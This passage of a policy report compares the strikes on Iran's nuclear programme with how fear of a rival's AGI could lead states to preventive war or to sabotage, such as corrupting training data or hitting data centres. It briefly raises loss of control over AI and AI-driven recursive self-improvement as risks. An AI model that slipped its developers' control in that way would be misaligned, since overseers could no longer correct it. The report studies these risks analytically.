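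By that summer, according to the Miami Herald, American analysts estimated that Iran would need up to a year to build a weapon, and in May 2026 they had not changed this estimate despite two months of renewed war. Two accounts of *US Intelligence Indicates Limited New Damage to Iran's Nuclear Program, Sources Say* (Slattery, Landay and Banco, 2026) differ on how long the first attack delayed Iran. JNS (2026), a Jewish news agency, says Iran needed three to six months before June 2025 and nine to twelve months afterwards, a delay of about six months between the midpoints. Iran Watch's summary gives nine months before and a year afterwards, a delay of three months.

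These figures are estimates of how long Iran would need to build a bomb once it decided to, and it may not have decided. A strike that adds six months delays a bomb only if Iran eventually decides to build one. In that case, the extra time gives other governments longer to notice and respond, which is useful only if they can see what Iran is doing.

The second war seems to have added little because, according to the same summary, it concentrated on Iran's conventional forces, although Israel hit some nuclear targets. Iran has also kept much of what it would need to build a bomb. The IAEA estimates that on 13 June 2025 Iran had 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to 60 per cent, which is close to weapons grade. PBS reported that the agency's director general, Rafael Grossi, said this could be enough for as many as ten bombs but did not mean Iran had one.

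Ephraim Asculai, an Israeli nuclear specialist, is more positive about the strikes. He told Cohen (2026, *The threat from Isfahan*) that they had significantly delayed the programme, though Iran still had the resources to rebuild it. His view and the intelligence estimates are compatible if the strikes destroyed much of Iran's capacity to produce enriched uranium in quantity but left enough material and expertise for a few bombs. Such a strike does more for a government that fears a large arsenal than for one that fears a single weapon.

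The attacks also made Iran's programme harder to observe. Inspectors had verified 432.9 kg of the 60 per cent uranium before June 2025, but a year later the IAEA could not say how much remained or where it was. It did not know the precise location of one of Iran's four declared enrichment plants. Reuters' *First IAEA report on Iran’s nuclear programme since February shows little change* (2026) notes that the agency's assessment had barely changed after three months of war. The unchanged assessment is weak evidence that the war did little damage, because inspectors had visited only the Bushehr power station.

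This loss of information can hasten the next attack, though it is not among Levy's conditions. Satellite images from before the second war showed regular traffic at the Isfahan tunnels where Iran had stored enriched uranium. Iran might have been moving the uranium, repairing the site or protecting it from another raid. Without inspectors, a frightened rival has little basis for choosing among these explanations. On 13 November 2026, CBS News' *Live Updates* reported that the IAEA was "increasingly concerned" about Iran's refusal to let it into Isfahan.

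A target can also rebuild its nuclear programme in a form that is harder to destroy. According to Al-Monitor's *Iran’s Pickaxe mountain tests limits of Trump’s military options* (2026), a Pentagon agency has hurried to test munitions that may penetrate deeper than the bombs dropped on Iran's two main enrichment plants. If Iran moves its most important work deeper underground, a second strike is less likely to succeed than the first, even if the attacker's aircraft meet no resistance.

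Iran's conventional forces may be recovering quickly too. Western officials cited in *Iran rebuilds missile and drone factories, replenishes arsenal despite US-Israeli strikes* (Ben Ari, 2026) said in October that Iran was well stocked with ballistic and anti-ship missiles, though the White House disputed this. Iran has responded to the second war by contesting control of the Strait of Hormuz, through which much of the world's oil passes, and Brent crude rose from about $72 a barrel in late February to almost $96 in mid-November. By Levy's test, a gain of three to six months looks small beside such costs, unless the attackers highly value the damage to Iran's other forces.

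### Why an agreement became harder to reach

The attacks may also have increased Iran's desire for a bomb, as the Osirak raid may have increased Iraq's. Mauroni (2026), in *Iran's Nuclear Options*, endorses an analysis by Ken Campbell, who thinks the main question now is whether the war has increased Tehran's incentive to finish a weapon. Iranian leaders could reasonably conclude that being close to a bomb brought on two attacks and that having one would have prevented them, but they could also conclude that another attempt would bring a third attack.

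The June memorandum tried to limit the source of Iran's potential power directly, as Chadefaux's theory implies it should. AP's *US and Iran sign initial deal to end war* (2026) describes terms under which Iran would at least dilute its enriched uranium and the United States would waive sanctions without permanently ending them. Washington could restore the sanctions with a decision, while Iran would need time and working centrifuges to enrich the uranium again.

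In the standard bargaining model, only the rising state has a commitment problem, but here the stronger states have one too. Iran has little reason to trust that they would leave it alone after it gave up its uranium, particularly since the second war began two days after a round of talks. In November, Iran's top security official repeated that the uranium would not leave the country under any deal, according to RFE/RL's *Iranian Security Chief Insists Enriched Uranium Won't Leave Country*. The refusal sustains the fear that led to the attacks, but if Iran gave up the uranium, it would lose its main bargaining asset before it had any assurance against another attack.

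## How a rival's rising AI capability could look like a closing window

Governments that feared an Iraqi or Iranian bomb knew roughly what to look for, because a bomb needs plutonium or enriched uranium and somewhere to make it. Progress in artificial intelligence is harder to judge from outside. Strategists worry most about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds human performance on a broad range of tasks. If leaders think the first country to build AGI will gain a large and lasting military advantage, a rival's progress could alarm them much as Russia's new railways alarmed German generals before 1914.

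Burdette and Demelash (2025), in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, examined this possibility. They took rapid progress towards AGI as given and asked what it would do to relations between states. Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, quotes their key variables from the version published by RAND in the newsletter *Import AI 430* (2025):

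1. what kind of shift in the balance of power leaders expect
2. how effective different preventive strategies would be
3. how much those strategies would cost
4. how inevitable conflict with the rival seems, counting excessive demands from a stronger rival as well as war

The list is close to Levy's. The main difference is that Burdette and Demelash consider several preventive strategies, each with its own effectiveness and drawbacks. This suits AI, because a worried government's options range from hacking a laboratory to bombing it.

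One analysis covers three scenarios for how preventive pressure might lead to military action. Its main conclusions are that war is unlikely in absolute terms, but that a state is more likely to attack to preserve its own monopoly on AGI than to stop a rival from gaining one. Both are judgements, since no country has yet been through such a contest.

### How large and how sudden the shift would be

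The preventive motive depends on what leaders expect AGI to do, whether or not they are right. Karl Mueller, who led RAND's earlier study of striking first, makes this point in the essay collection *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025). Clark reports that Burdette and Demelash think an attack is most likely if leaders expect AGI to bring explosive economic growth and decisive military advantages, especially if they also expect rapid change and a lasting lead for whoever gets it first.

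The advantage may not be automatic. In *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), Jacob Stokes, a former White House official now at the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, argues that a state would have to turn AGI into wealth and power by applying it to particular tasks at a lower cost than the alternatives. He lists five ways AGI could affect the balance between the United States and China: economic growth, influence over information, new military capabilities, loss of control over the AI, and political effects. Some of these could hurt the country that has AGI. For example, a state that lost control of its system might end up weaker than its rival.

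Armed forces also take time to absorb new technology. Richard Danzig, a former US Navy secretary, compared the problem to setting a feast before someone whose jaw will not open (interview in Pruet, Makanju and colleagues, *AI and International Security*, 2026). If adoption is slow everywhere, a state that is behind in AI has years to respond, and AGI would be closer to the gradual economic growth in Levy's theory than to a step-level shift.

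AI could also produce sudden military changes without transforming the economy. As an illustration rather than a forecast, Pruet and colleagues at OpenAI imagine that AI makes research on undersea sensors ten times faster from 2030. By 2040, a navy could have sensors that would otherwise have taken a century to develop. Nuclear-armed submarines deter attack because they are hard to find, so a rival that learned to track them would have crossed an important threshold, even if its fleet and economy had barely grown. The scenario shows why leaders might fear one application of AI long before they agree that anyone has built AGI.

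### Whether a lead would last

If every breakthrough spreads to rivals within a year, coming second is unpleasant but tolerable. A state has much more to fear if the leader can use its AI to build better AI and pull further ahead.

The United States currently has a small lead over China in AI. In September 2026, The Star's *US urged to consider military strikes to stop China achieving AGI first* (2026) put that lead at a matter of months for the most advanced models, citing the research group Epoch AI. Chinese companies have also released increasingly capable open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, as CNAS (2026) noted the same month. These comparisons cover only released models, and laboratories do not release some of their best systems, so neither government can be sure how large the gap is.

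How much a lead of a few months matters depends on the speed of progress. Suppose one could measure AI capability on a single scale. If capability doubled every year, a country six months ahead would have a 41 per cent advantage, but if it doubled every month, that country would be 64 times as capable as its rival. A government that expects AI to speed up AI development could therefore fear a gap that looks harmless today.

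The same gap could give both countries a preventive motive. American leaders might notice that China is close behind and expect to lose their lead. Chinese leaders might expect the United States to reach AGI first and then pull away. Each would see its own country as the declining state, as American and Japanese leaders may have done in 1941. In this case, though, they would disagree about how the same technology would develop.

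### What leaders expect the rival to do

A lasting lead is frightening mainly if the rival seems likely to exploit it. A government might tolerate an ally's AGI but regard the same system in a hostile country as a threat to its own independence. Leaders would most fear a rival gaining a decisive strategic advantage, a lead so great that its holder could impose its will on all rivals and keep that position. Leaders who foresaw this would expect very poor terms even if they expected peace.

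Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, point out that a government cannot easily hold this belief about itself alone. They examine an argument that the United States should race to build superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. The argument assumes that superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage and that states put survival first. If those assumptions are true, China has a strong reason to stop the United States from winning, so the same assumptions imply that racing could cause a great-power war.

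China's leaders may not share these assumptions. Stokes finds that AGI is moving up Beijing's list of priorities but does not guide the Chinese AI community as it does Silicon Valley, and perhaps never will. Leaders who see AI mainly as a way to improve factories and public services have less reason to fear an American lead in AGI, or to attack because of it. They could change their minds quickly, though, if American officials kept saying that AGI would decide the contest between the two countries.

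Clark sees a dilemma for people who advise governments. Officials need to know how powerful AI may become, but the more convinced they are that it will be powerful, the more tempting a preventive attack may look. Keeping them uninformed would also be risky, because they could then learn of a rival's progress suddenly, with little time to think. Advisers could explain both how large the military effects might be and how uncertain they are.

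### How much time force could buy

Data centres, which house the computer chips that train and run AI, are tempting targets. Brookings describes them as costly to conceal and often physically vulnerable. On 1 March 2026, Iranian drones damaged three Amazon data centres in the Middle East, cutting power and setting off sprinklers that caused further damage. Those data centres were outside the United States, however. According to the Modern War Institute at West Point, most American and Chinese data centres will be inside their own countries, which protects them from all but the most aggressive attacks.

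*Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, a paper by a RAND researcher, argues that neither country could hit the hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. Iran's enrichment programme depended on only a few main sites, yet two wars did not end it.

Even a very successful strike might not delay the target for long if the target could keep buying chips. Suppose a country's stock of AI chips doubles every year, and an attack destroys 90 per cent of the stock but does not interrupt the supply of new chips. The table shows how long after the attack the country would reach various stock sizes.

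| Stock, as a multiple of its size before the attack | Planned date | Date after the attack | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Already reached | 11.1 months | 11.1 months |
| 2 | 12 months | 18.4 months | 6.4 months |
| 4 | 24 months | 27.5 months | 3.5 months |
| 8 | 36 months | 37.8 months | 1.8 months |

The delay shrinks because new chips soon outnumber the destroyed ones. The attacker could gain more time by also destroying chip factories, or by bombing each new data centre, but either would mean a much larger war. The attacked country could recover faster than the table suggests by giving its surviving chips to its best laboratory. Its researchers would also keep what they had learned.

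The value of gaining six months depends on the answers to the earlier questions. With the two countries only months apart, six months could change which reaches AGI first. Leaders might value that highly if the winner's advantage would last for decades, but a war would gain them very little if the loser would catch up within a year anyway.

Burdette and Demelash suggest making attacks less attractive by dispersing data centres, hardening them and building spares, so that AGI development does not depend on a few sites. This should help once the work is finished. Until then, a rival can see that the targets will be harder to destroy in three years than they are now, which gives it a reason to attack sooner. Building quietly or quickly would reduce this problem.

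### Sabotage that falls short of war

Strategists often propose sabotage. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) expect rivals to answer any bid for unilateral dominance in AI with "preventive sabotage", and they discuss methods ranging from covertly degrading an AI project to physically damaging it. All of these methods would serve the preventive motive, but few would be preventive war in Levy's sense, because he reserves the term for forceful military responses.

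Hackers who quietly corrupt the data from which a rival's model learns may delay the model by months without using force. A missile attack on one data centre would be a preventive strike, and would become part of a preventive war only if the attacker's strategy, or the fighting that followed, were much broader. Agents who set fire to an electrical transformer are harder to classify, as with the weapons factory discussed earlier, because they use force but try to hide who sent them.

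Burdette and Demelash's low estimate of the probability of war is compatible with a good deal of sabotage, because leaders who would never bomb a nuclear-armed country might still hack its laboratories. The abstract of the revised paper, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, refers to preventive attacks as well as war, but it describes only war as improbable in absolute terms.

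### Catching up, stealing and withholding chips

A state that fears falling behind can also spend more on its own AI, steal the leader's technology or restrict what the leader can buy. In Levy's terms, each of these measures makes force less necessary if leaders expect the measure to work in time.

Theft is unusually promising for AI because a trained model is a computer file. A spy who copied it would give the laggard much of what the leader had paid for, although the laggard would still need enough chips to run the model. Good security protects the leader's advantage, but it also harms stability by removing one of the laggard's alternatives to an attack. Poor security shortens the leader's monopoly, which could encourage the leader to use it quickly.

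Export controls slow the state that is catching up. Stokes recommends making sure that American resources and technology do not help China develop AI. American policy has not been consistent. In December 2025, President Trump agreed to let Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, sell its H200 chip to approved Chinese customers.

Controls on chips can reassure the country that imposes them and alarm their target, as the American oil embargo alarmed Japan in 1941. But Japan would have run out of oil, whereas China keeps the chips it already has and can make more of its own. Chip controls are therefore more likely to cause a slow relative decline than to set a date by which Chinese leaders must act.

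A state could also prepare to live with a rival's AGI. Frelinger and Mueller (2026) recommend in *The AGI Rideout Strategy* that the United States make its AI industry more resilient and develop ways to counter an adversary's AI-enabled forces, whichever country gets to AGI first. If these preparations succeeded, they would weaken the preventive motive, because leaders would have less to fear from coming second.

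Diplomacy is another alternative. The American and Chinese leaders discussed AI in Beijing in May 2026 and, as Stokes notes, told their representatives to set up a channel for further talks. Any agreement would have to overcome the usual commitment problem, since a side that promised not to exploit AGI might break that promise once it had the technology.

### Why the leader may have more reason to attack

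The state that wins the race to AGI may be more likely to attack than the one that loses it. Even with a monopoly on AGI, a state can be declining in Levy's sense if it expects its rival to catch up, and several of his conditions would then favour an attack.

| | State about to lose the race | State that already has AGI |
|---|---|---|
| What it fears | Living under a rival's monopoly | Losing its own monopoly |
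| Evidence that AGI matters | Mainly forecasts and intelligence | Its own experience |
| Means of attack | Its existing forces | Its existing forces, with help from AGI |
| What delay achieves | It postpones the rival's advantage | It prolongs the state's own advantage |

The laggard would have to start a war based on a prediction, against a country that may already be stronger. Levy found that weak states rarely do this. The leader would know what AGI could do and might be able to use it to disable the rival's laboratories at lower risk. The leader would also have a valuable position to lose, and people seem to take more risks to keep what they have than to gain more.

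Fear, however, gives the laggard the stronger motive to attack, because it may expect domination while the leader may expect only parity. American officials in the early 1950s also expected parity with the Soviet Union, and the United States did not attack. Burdette and Demelash's conclusion is therefore most convincing if the leader's better opportunity outweighs the laggard's greater fear. A leader with a large enough advantage might not need to attack, because it could threaten its rival into stopping its AI development.

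The American monopoly on nuclear weapons from 1945 to 1949 is the obvious precedent, and it counts somewhat against expecting a preventive attack. The United States knew what the bomb could do and still let its monopoly end. But its small arsenal and poor intelligence on the Soviet Union would have made an attack difficult. A country with AGI might have better intelligence and less destructive ways to act.

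### One state on the cusp

Stokes divides the contest into four phases: both states are pursuing AGI, one is on the cusp of it, only one has it, or both have it. The state that is behind should have the strongest motive to attack in the cusp phase, when AGI seems real enough to fear and an attack could still stop the rival from getting it. Burdette and Demelash's comparison implies that the next phase, when one state has a monopoly, is more dangerous. Stokes warns that the phases might blur together if AGI arrives gradually or nobody can observe its arrival.

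Either country could be the laggard in this scheme. *Former Obama Admin Official Says It's Time To Consider Military Strikes on Chinese Data Centers* (Wilkins, 2026) quotes Stokes as writing that a "laggard state" might sabotage the leader's systems by physical infiltration or cyberattack, and that cyberattacks "might not provoke large-scale retaliation". For an American government, the cusp phase would probably follow an unexpected Chinese breakthrough, since the United States is now ahead.

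To keep China from building AGI, Stokes formally recommends only a scenario exercise in which officials would explore when and how their country might intervene. The exercise would not commit anyone to an attack, and it could persuade the participants that an attack would fail. Stokes also recommends preparing to reverse engineer or steal the technology if China gets it first.

Press coverage focused on military strikes. In The Star's headline, Stokes urged the United States to consider them. The story reported that, at an online event, he wanted agencies to start working out what intelligence they would need to justify extreme measures. Wilkins described the idea as bombing Chinese data centres "to smithereens". The story later entered the OECD's database of AI incidents with an AI-generated summary titled *US Think Tank Proposes Military Strikes on Chinese AI Data Centers*.

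Stokes does discuss the strikes that the journalists described, but he calls them the most dangerous option and the one most likely to lead to war, in a passage quoted by the French site Developpez.com. A foreign government may not distinguish between planning for a measure, considering it and proposing it. Hu Xijin, a former editor of a Chinese state newspaper, responded that China would answer such an attack with missiles against the American homeland, according to the Taiwanese news site 三立新聞網 (SETN). Hu does not speak for the Chinese government, but the exchange shows how contingency planning can make each side think the other expects a fight.

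### When nobody can see the window close

German generals in 1914 could name the year Russia would finish rearming, but there is no comparable date for AI. In her essay in the RAND collection, Kreps argues that the main danger comes from this ambiguity, not from AGI itself. She calls the period before AGI arrives the "pre-AGI zone". Outsiders can count missiles, but much AI progress is hidden in data, code and private computers. States that cannot see what a rival has achieved may assume the worst and strike early.

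Suppose leaders believe that a rival will reach AGI within the next five years, with each year equally likely, and that an attack would be useless afterwards. If they could see AGI coming, they could spend most of the time on diplomacy and attack only at the end. If they cannot, waiting two years means a 40 per cent chance that the window has already closed without their knowing. This gives them a reason to hurry now. By the fourth year, however, the same uncertainty would discourage an attack, because it would probably come too late.

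Uncertainty can also restrain leaders from the start, since they may hesitate to risk a war over AGI that might be twenty years away or might never give anyone a decisive advantage. The RAND researcher who doubted that either country could hit enough targets also doubts that intelligence on a rival's AI would be reliable enough to justify war, partly because there is no obvious threshold for attacking. Uncertainty is most dangerous when leaders are sure that AGI will be decisive and unsure only about when it will arrive.

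Kreps proposes developing AGI quickly and openly enough for rivals to follow one another's progress, for example through published tests and records of computing and energy use. The case for openness is stronger than that for speed. Openness would reassure a government that had overestimated its rival, much as inspections can. Faster progress would shorten the ambiguous period, but it would also make the shift in power more sudden, and in Powell's model sudden shifts are the hardest to settle by bargaining. Brundage, writing in the same collection, adds that companies and countries neglect safety when they are in a hurry.

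Kreps also assumed that full AGI was probably 15 to 30 years away, which would leave plenty of time to agree on what to disclose. Many forecasts are now much shorter. Stokes recommends that the United States develop a technically sophisticated way to track the inputs to AGI and the performance of the most advanced systems. That would reduce the risk of attacking a rival that was far from AGI. If the rival was close, American leaders would also learn how little time they had left.

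## Whether fear of a rival's AI would lead to an attack

Strategists who agree that a rival's AI could frighten a government disagree about what that government would do next. Some expect it to sabotage the rival's AI projects almost routinely. Others think nuclear weapons make an attack too dangerous and unnecessary. The two groups disagree about whether losing the AI race would leave a nuclear-armed country at its rival's mercy, and about what its leaders would believe.

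### A standoff built on sabotage

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang expect preventive sabotage to produce a standoff they call mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM. The name echoes mutual assured destruction, the Cold War condition in which each superpower could destroy the other even after suffering a first strike.

Most of the reasoning in *Superintelligence Strategy* is preventive. It compares a country with sole control of superintelligence to the Spanish conquistadors facing the Aztecs. Rivals therefore have reason to act before their window of opportunity closes. In Levy's terms, they expect a fast and very deep decline and can still do something about it. A second fear, that the leading country will lose control of its AI, fits Levy's theory less well because it concerns an accident rather than a shift in power towards a rival. It could also alarm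 the country's allies.

*AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) describes MAIM as "AI preemption" and compares it to American action against Iran's nuclear programme. By the definitions used here, both are prevention. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that a bid for total dominance could itself count as an act of war, which would make sabotage self-defence. This argument has the same weakness as earlier attempts to relax the test of imminence, because the attacker decides when a rival's research has become aggression.

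They hope the threat of sabotage will discourage the bid in the first place. States would start with mild sabotage and escalate only if the rival carried on, while talking about what they would not tolerate. The clearest trigger they propose is an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems develop new AI without human help. They expect this to take months or years to produce superintelligence, but David Abecassis, a critic they cite, thinks it might take only days or weeks, which would leave rivals little time to respond.

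Other critics doubt that the threat of sabotage would deter anyone, because a country that stops its project to avoid sabotage loses much the same thing as one whose project is sabotaged. Michael Mazarr of RAND adds, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, that a country might race faster, hoping to reach superintelligence before an attack and then use it to prevent one. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the racing country would have to spend heavily on protection and might choose less alarming methods. Their reply supports the claim that sabotage could slow a race better than it supports the claim that sabotage could prevent one.

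Mazarr also thinks MAIM gets the lesson of the Cold War backwards. Nuclear deterrence was stable because neither side could gain by striking first, whereas MAIM depends on both sides being ready to strike first. The best answer to him is that if a rival's data centres will be as easy to sabotage next year as they are today, the window stays open and a worried government can wait. Hendrycks and Khoja therefore warn against protecting AI projects so heavily that rivals see it as a drastic escalation. But leaders have to believe that sabotage will still work later, and a recursion would make them doubt it.

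### What a nuclear-armed loser has to fear

James Fearon, whose bargaining model of war appeared earlier in this report, argues in the RAND collection by Kreps and colleagues that a country might lose the race to AGI and still be safe from conquest. Nuclear powers can destroy each other's cities without first defeating each other's armies, and he thinks AGI is very unlikely to change that.

Fearon points to North Korea, which has about 7 per cent of the population of the United States and a tiny economy, but whose nuclear weapons make it quite secure against invasion. American superiority has not stopped it from developing more. He compares conflict before the nuclear age to a wrestling match, which the stronger side tends to win. Conflict between nuclear powers is more like an auction in which each side bids by accepting a greater risk of nuclear war, so a weaker state that cares more about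 the dispute may outbid a stronger one.

A country with AGI would need a near-perfect defence or a first strike that destroyed all of its rival's nuclear weapons to escape this situation. If the rival has 200 weapons in separate places, and the attacker has an independent 99 per cent chance of destroying each one, the chance of destroying them all is only about 13 per cent. Even with a 99.9 per cent chance for each weapon, there is an 18 per cent chance that at least one survives. Nobody could rehearse the whole operation, so Fearon doubts that AGI could reliably estimate the odds.

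The outcomes would not be independent if AGI found a single flaw that disabled many weapons at once, for example in the system that carries launch orders. Fearon replies that states can isolate these systems more thoroughly from outside networks. Disrupting communications would work only temporarily, so the attacker would still have to destroy the weapons or overthrow the government. A worried state could add decoys, or even hide nuclear devices inside its rival's territory. He accepts that such countermeasures could themselves be dangerous.

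If he is right, the preventive motive weakens. The loser of the race can still refuse demands on vital matters, so it has less to fear from waiting. It also has less to gain from attacking, because its rival has nuclear weapons too.

Fearon's argument is strongest against the fear of conquest. AGI could still help a country win a war over territory that matters less to its opponent, and he mentions that better targeting might help in a Chinese attack on Taiwan. Nuclear weapons also do little to deter political subversion, because a threat to start a nuclear war over propaganda is hard to believe. He expects AGI to spread distrust within societies but dismisses as fanciful the idea that it could persuade huge majorities of anything its owner chose. A government whose main worry is staying in power might find even the spread of distrust alarming.

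### When a false belief is enough

Mueller points out that leaders act on what they expect. Even if Fearon is right about AGI, they might therefore attack to forestall a disarming strike that no AI could carry out.

The earlier illustration of Levy's four expectations can show how much leaders' beliefs about a rival's AI matter. In the second row below, the cost of war rises from 20 to 80 to reflect nuclear weapons. In the third, the cost stays at 80, but leaders think a rival's AI will soon disarm them, so they expect no chance of winning later and a settlement no better than defeat.

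| Assumptions | War now | War later | Later settlement | War now looks better if the chance of a later war exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original figures | 50 | 20 | 60 | 0.25 |
| Nuclear war costs 80 | −10 | −40 | 60 | 0.7 |
| The same, but leaders expect AI to disarm them | −10 | −80 | 0 | 0.125 |

In the second row, leaders attack only if they think a later war is quite likely. In the third row, a one-in-eight chance of a later war is enough, although the military facts may be the same in both rows.

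Mueller does not think an attack is likely. For one to happen, the AI race would have to give leaders a motive, and deterrence would then have to fail. He expects major wars between great powers to remain the easiest to deter, because the harm they would do is so clear. He worries more about small or secret attacks, since leaders may think them safe and a small conflict can grow.

Mueller also suggests that Chinese leaders might let American companies make the breakthrough, then copy it and put it to better use. In that case, sabotage would damage research they hoped to steal. Mazarr reports that Chinese experts mostly see a gradual contest and do not think a moment of defeat is approaching. He expects advanced AI to arrive in many steps and at different speeds in different fields, so no single step would let one country dominate the other. But he concedes that leaders could change their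 minds if a clear threshold appeared.

### Odds and games

Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, breaks the MAIM forecast into three parts and gives rough odds for each, assuming that the United States is ahead:

1. There is a 70 per cent chance that Chinese leaders will believe an American monopoly on superintelligence would cost their country nearly all its power.
2. If they believe this, there is a 60 per cent chance that they will set American AI back six months or more by sabotage or force.
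3. If they do, there is a 60 per cent chance that Washington will give way.

Multiplying the three probabilities gives about 25 per cent for the whole forecast. The same figures imply a 42 per cent chance of effective Chinese attacks, and a 17 per cent chance that such attacks occur and the United States does not give way. The last case is probably the most dangerous, because each government would have shown that it was willing to escalate.

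Delaney's odds are personal judgements, and small changes to them make a large difference to the total. If each were 10 points lower, the total would be 15 per cent, and if each were 10 points higher, it would be 39 per cent. He counts cyberattacks as well as missile strikes, so his estimate is closer than it seems to the view of Burdette and Demelash, who think war is unlikely in absolute terms. He expects action mainly because of the commitment problem. He finds it hard to see what the United States could promise beforehand that would still bind it once other countries could no longer put pressure on it.

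Game theory is another way to reach the same conclusion. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) begins with a single round of the prisoner's dilemma between the United States and China. Cooperation would bring the most economic growth, but the two sides sabotage each other. To see why, suppose some invented payoffs in which each country gets 3 if both cooperate and 2 if both sabotage. If only one sabotages, it gets 4 and the other gets 1. Each country therefore gains 1 by choosing sabotage, whatever the other does.

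Root then adds powerful new weapons, repeated rounds and the option of striking first, and finds that each makes the rivalry less stable. Repeated rounds often help players cooperate by letting them punish cheating later, but this does not work if one round could make the winner too strong to punish.

Root finds that accumulating shared risks, such as misuse or AI that does not do what its makers intend, could create conditions for cooperation. In the invented example, suppose any sabotage also raises the risk of a catastrophe that costs each country 2. A country that sabotages a cooperative partner now gets 2, less than the 3 it would get by cooperating. But if it expects sabotage, it still does better to sabotage too (0) than to cooperate (−1). Cooperation can therefore last as long as each side trusts the other to cooperate.

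Another RAND study models an earlier choice, whether to speed up work on AGI. It assumes that each country weighs the perceived benefit of being first against perceived risks, including loss of control and war between great powers. According to RAND's newsletter summary, fear of falling behind could produce a prisoner's dilemma, but the two governments might instead decide that the risks outweigh the advantage of being first.

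These models show which assumptions matter, but not whether those assumptions are true. If a model assumes that being first brings an enormous advantage, racing and sabotage follow fairly easily. Fearon's argument about nuclear weapons directly challenges that assumption.

### Changing the calculation

A government can weaken the preventive motive by changing any of the expectations behind it. The table shows the effect of four kinds of measure on the original figures, which gave a threshold of 0.25.

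| Measure | What it changes | Example | New threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protecting AI facilities | The attacker's chance of success now | Falls from 0.7 to 0.5 | 0.75 |
| Threatening retaliation | The cost of attacking now | Rises from 20 to 30 | 0.5 |
| Reassuring the worried state | The settlement it expects later | Improves from 60 to 70 | 0.4 |
| Preparing to live with a rival's AGI | The worried state's chance in a later war | Rises from 0.4 to 0.6 | 0.5 |

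Reassurance can also lower the expected chance of a later war, possibly below the threshold. None of these measures slows the shift in power. To slow it, the two countries would need to limit AI development, by agreement or under threat of sabotage.

The first three measures correspond to what Mueller calls protecting, threatening and reassuring. Protection includes active defences, concealment and spare capacity. It does not depend on a rival believing any promise or threat, but the owner pays for it in advance and may slow its own AI work. An attacker can also look for what the owner has left unprotected. Mueller also counts attacks on the rival's means of attack as protection, although these could start the war the defender wants to avoid.

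The threat of retaliation in kind may not deter an attack. Mueller notes that a country losing the race might gladly sacrifice its own data centres to destroy the leader's, and compares this to trading a rook for a queen in chess. The leader therefore has to threaten something worse, but a threat of massive retaliation for a minor cyberattack is hard to believe. The attacker may also hope that nobody will identify it. Better ways of tracing attacks would help deter them without threatening countries that had no plan to attack.

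Reassurance makes peace more attractive to the worried state. Mueller thinks Chinese leaders facing a decisive defeat in AI might feel as desperate as Japan's leaders did in 1941. He recommends that the leading country not exaggerate what AGI will do for its military power. The American government has limited control over such exaggeration, because AI companies have reason to make large claims to investors.

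Protecting an AI industry can conflict with reassuring a rival. Hardened data centres are more difficult to attack, but a rival may find a vulnerable industry less frightening. Mueller points out that it would be hard to make the American industry vulnerable enough to reassure a rival, because it is large, has much spare capacity and belongs to several private companies.

### Making restraint believable

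The most difficult promise to make is that a country will not abuse overwhelming power once it has it. Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, ask how the United States could convince rivals that it would not use AI to threaten their survival. They first consider four kinds of costly signal:

- A state ties its hands by making a broken promise expensive, for example by giving a public pledge that would damage its reputation if it broke it.
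- It pays a sunk cost immediately, whatever it does later.
- It pays instalment costs in the future, again whatever it does.
- It pays a reducible cost immediately and recovers it only by keeping its promise.

Sunk and instalment costs are poor signals of restraint here. Suppose dominating its rivals is worth 100 to an aggressive government and nothing to a restrained one, and either would lose 20 in a preventive war. The restrained government would give up as much as 20 to avoid the war. The aggressive one would give up as much as 120, because it would avoid the war and then dominate its rivals. The aggressive government would therefore make any sacrifice that the restrained one would, so rivals can't tell from the sacrifice which kind of government they face.

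The other two signals can work because they penalise the abuse of power directly. In Patell and Guest's model of a state that ties its hands, the penalty must be at least as large as the gain from domination, so in this example it must be at least 100. The main difficulty, which they call the power shift problem, is that the penalty could lose its force as the state grows more powerful. If AI made the American economy ten times larger, the United States might be able to afford a fine that looks ruinous today. A dominant country might also stop caring about its reputation.

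The other obstacle, which they call the type shift problem, is that intentions may change. A president who sincerely wants restraint may lose an election, or may change their mind when domination becomes possible. Even an honest signal about what leaders want today gives limited information about what their successors will want.

Patell and Guest therefore also consider "foreclosure guarantees", which would remove the option of domination. For example, the United States might build AI systems that could not design certain weapons or would refuse to do so. If such a guarantee worked, neither the size of the temptation nor a change of president would matter. But developers cannot yet make AI refuse reliably, and rivals would have to check that no secret systems lacked these limits. An AI that kept to the limits might still make scientific discoveries with military uses, or help to build a successor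 that did not.

One of Patell and Guest's more speculative ideas is to keep many American AI chips in a country the United States does not control. Americans could use the chips remotely, and the host could destroy them if the United States attacked a rival. A sufficiently powerful United States might seize the chips first, but it would then have to overcome the host and the rival at once. Patell and Guest also discuss weapons that could fire only after an enemy attack. They think the United States is very unlikely to accept such limits today.

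Partial reassurance may be enough to prevent an attack if rivals are uncertain about the threat. Suppose Chinese leaders see a 50 per cent chance that AI can give anyone a decisive strategic advantage, a 50 per cent chance that the United States would get it first, and a 60 per cent chance that it would then threaten China's survival. Multiplied together, these put the overall danger at 15 per cent. If American restraint halves the last figure to 30 per cent, the overall danger falls to 7.5 per cent, and leaders who would attack only above 10 per cent would not attack.

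Such measures might include giving Congress more control over first strikes, or adding respect for other countries' sovereignty to the documents that set out how AI systems should behave. They would only need to last until China caught up or found another way to protect itself. They could also backfire, because new rules for secret AI weapons might convince Chinese leaders that such weapons were close.

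Hendrycks and Khoja hold that states cannot trust a rival with superintelligence. Patell and Guest largely agree that restraint would be hard to prove to a government certain of American dominance and hostility. Their case is much stronger for governments unsure of either.

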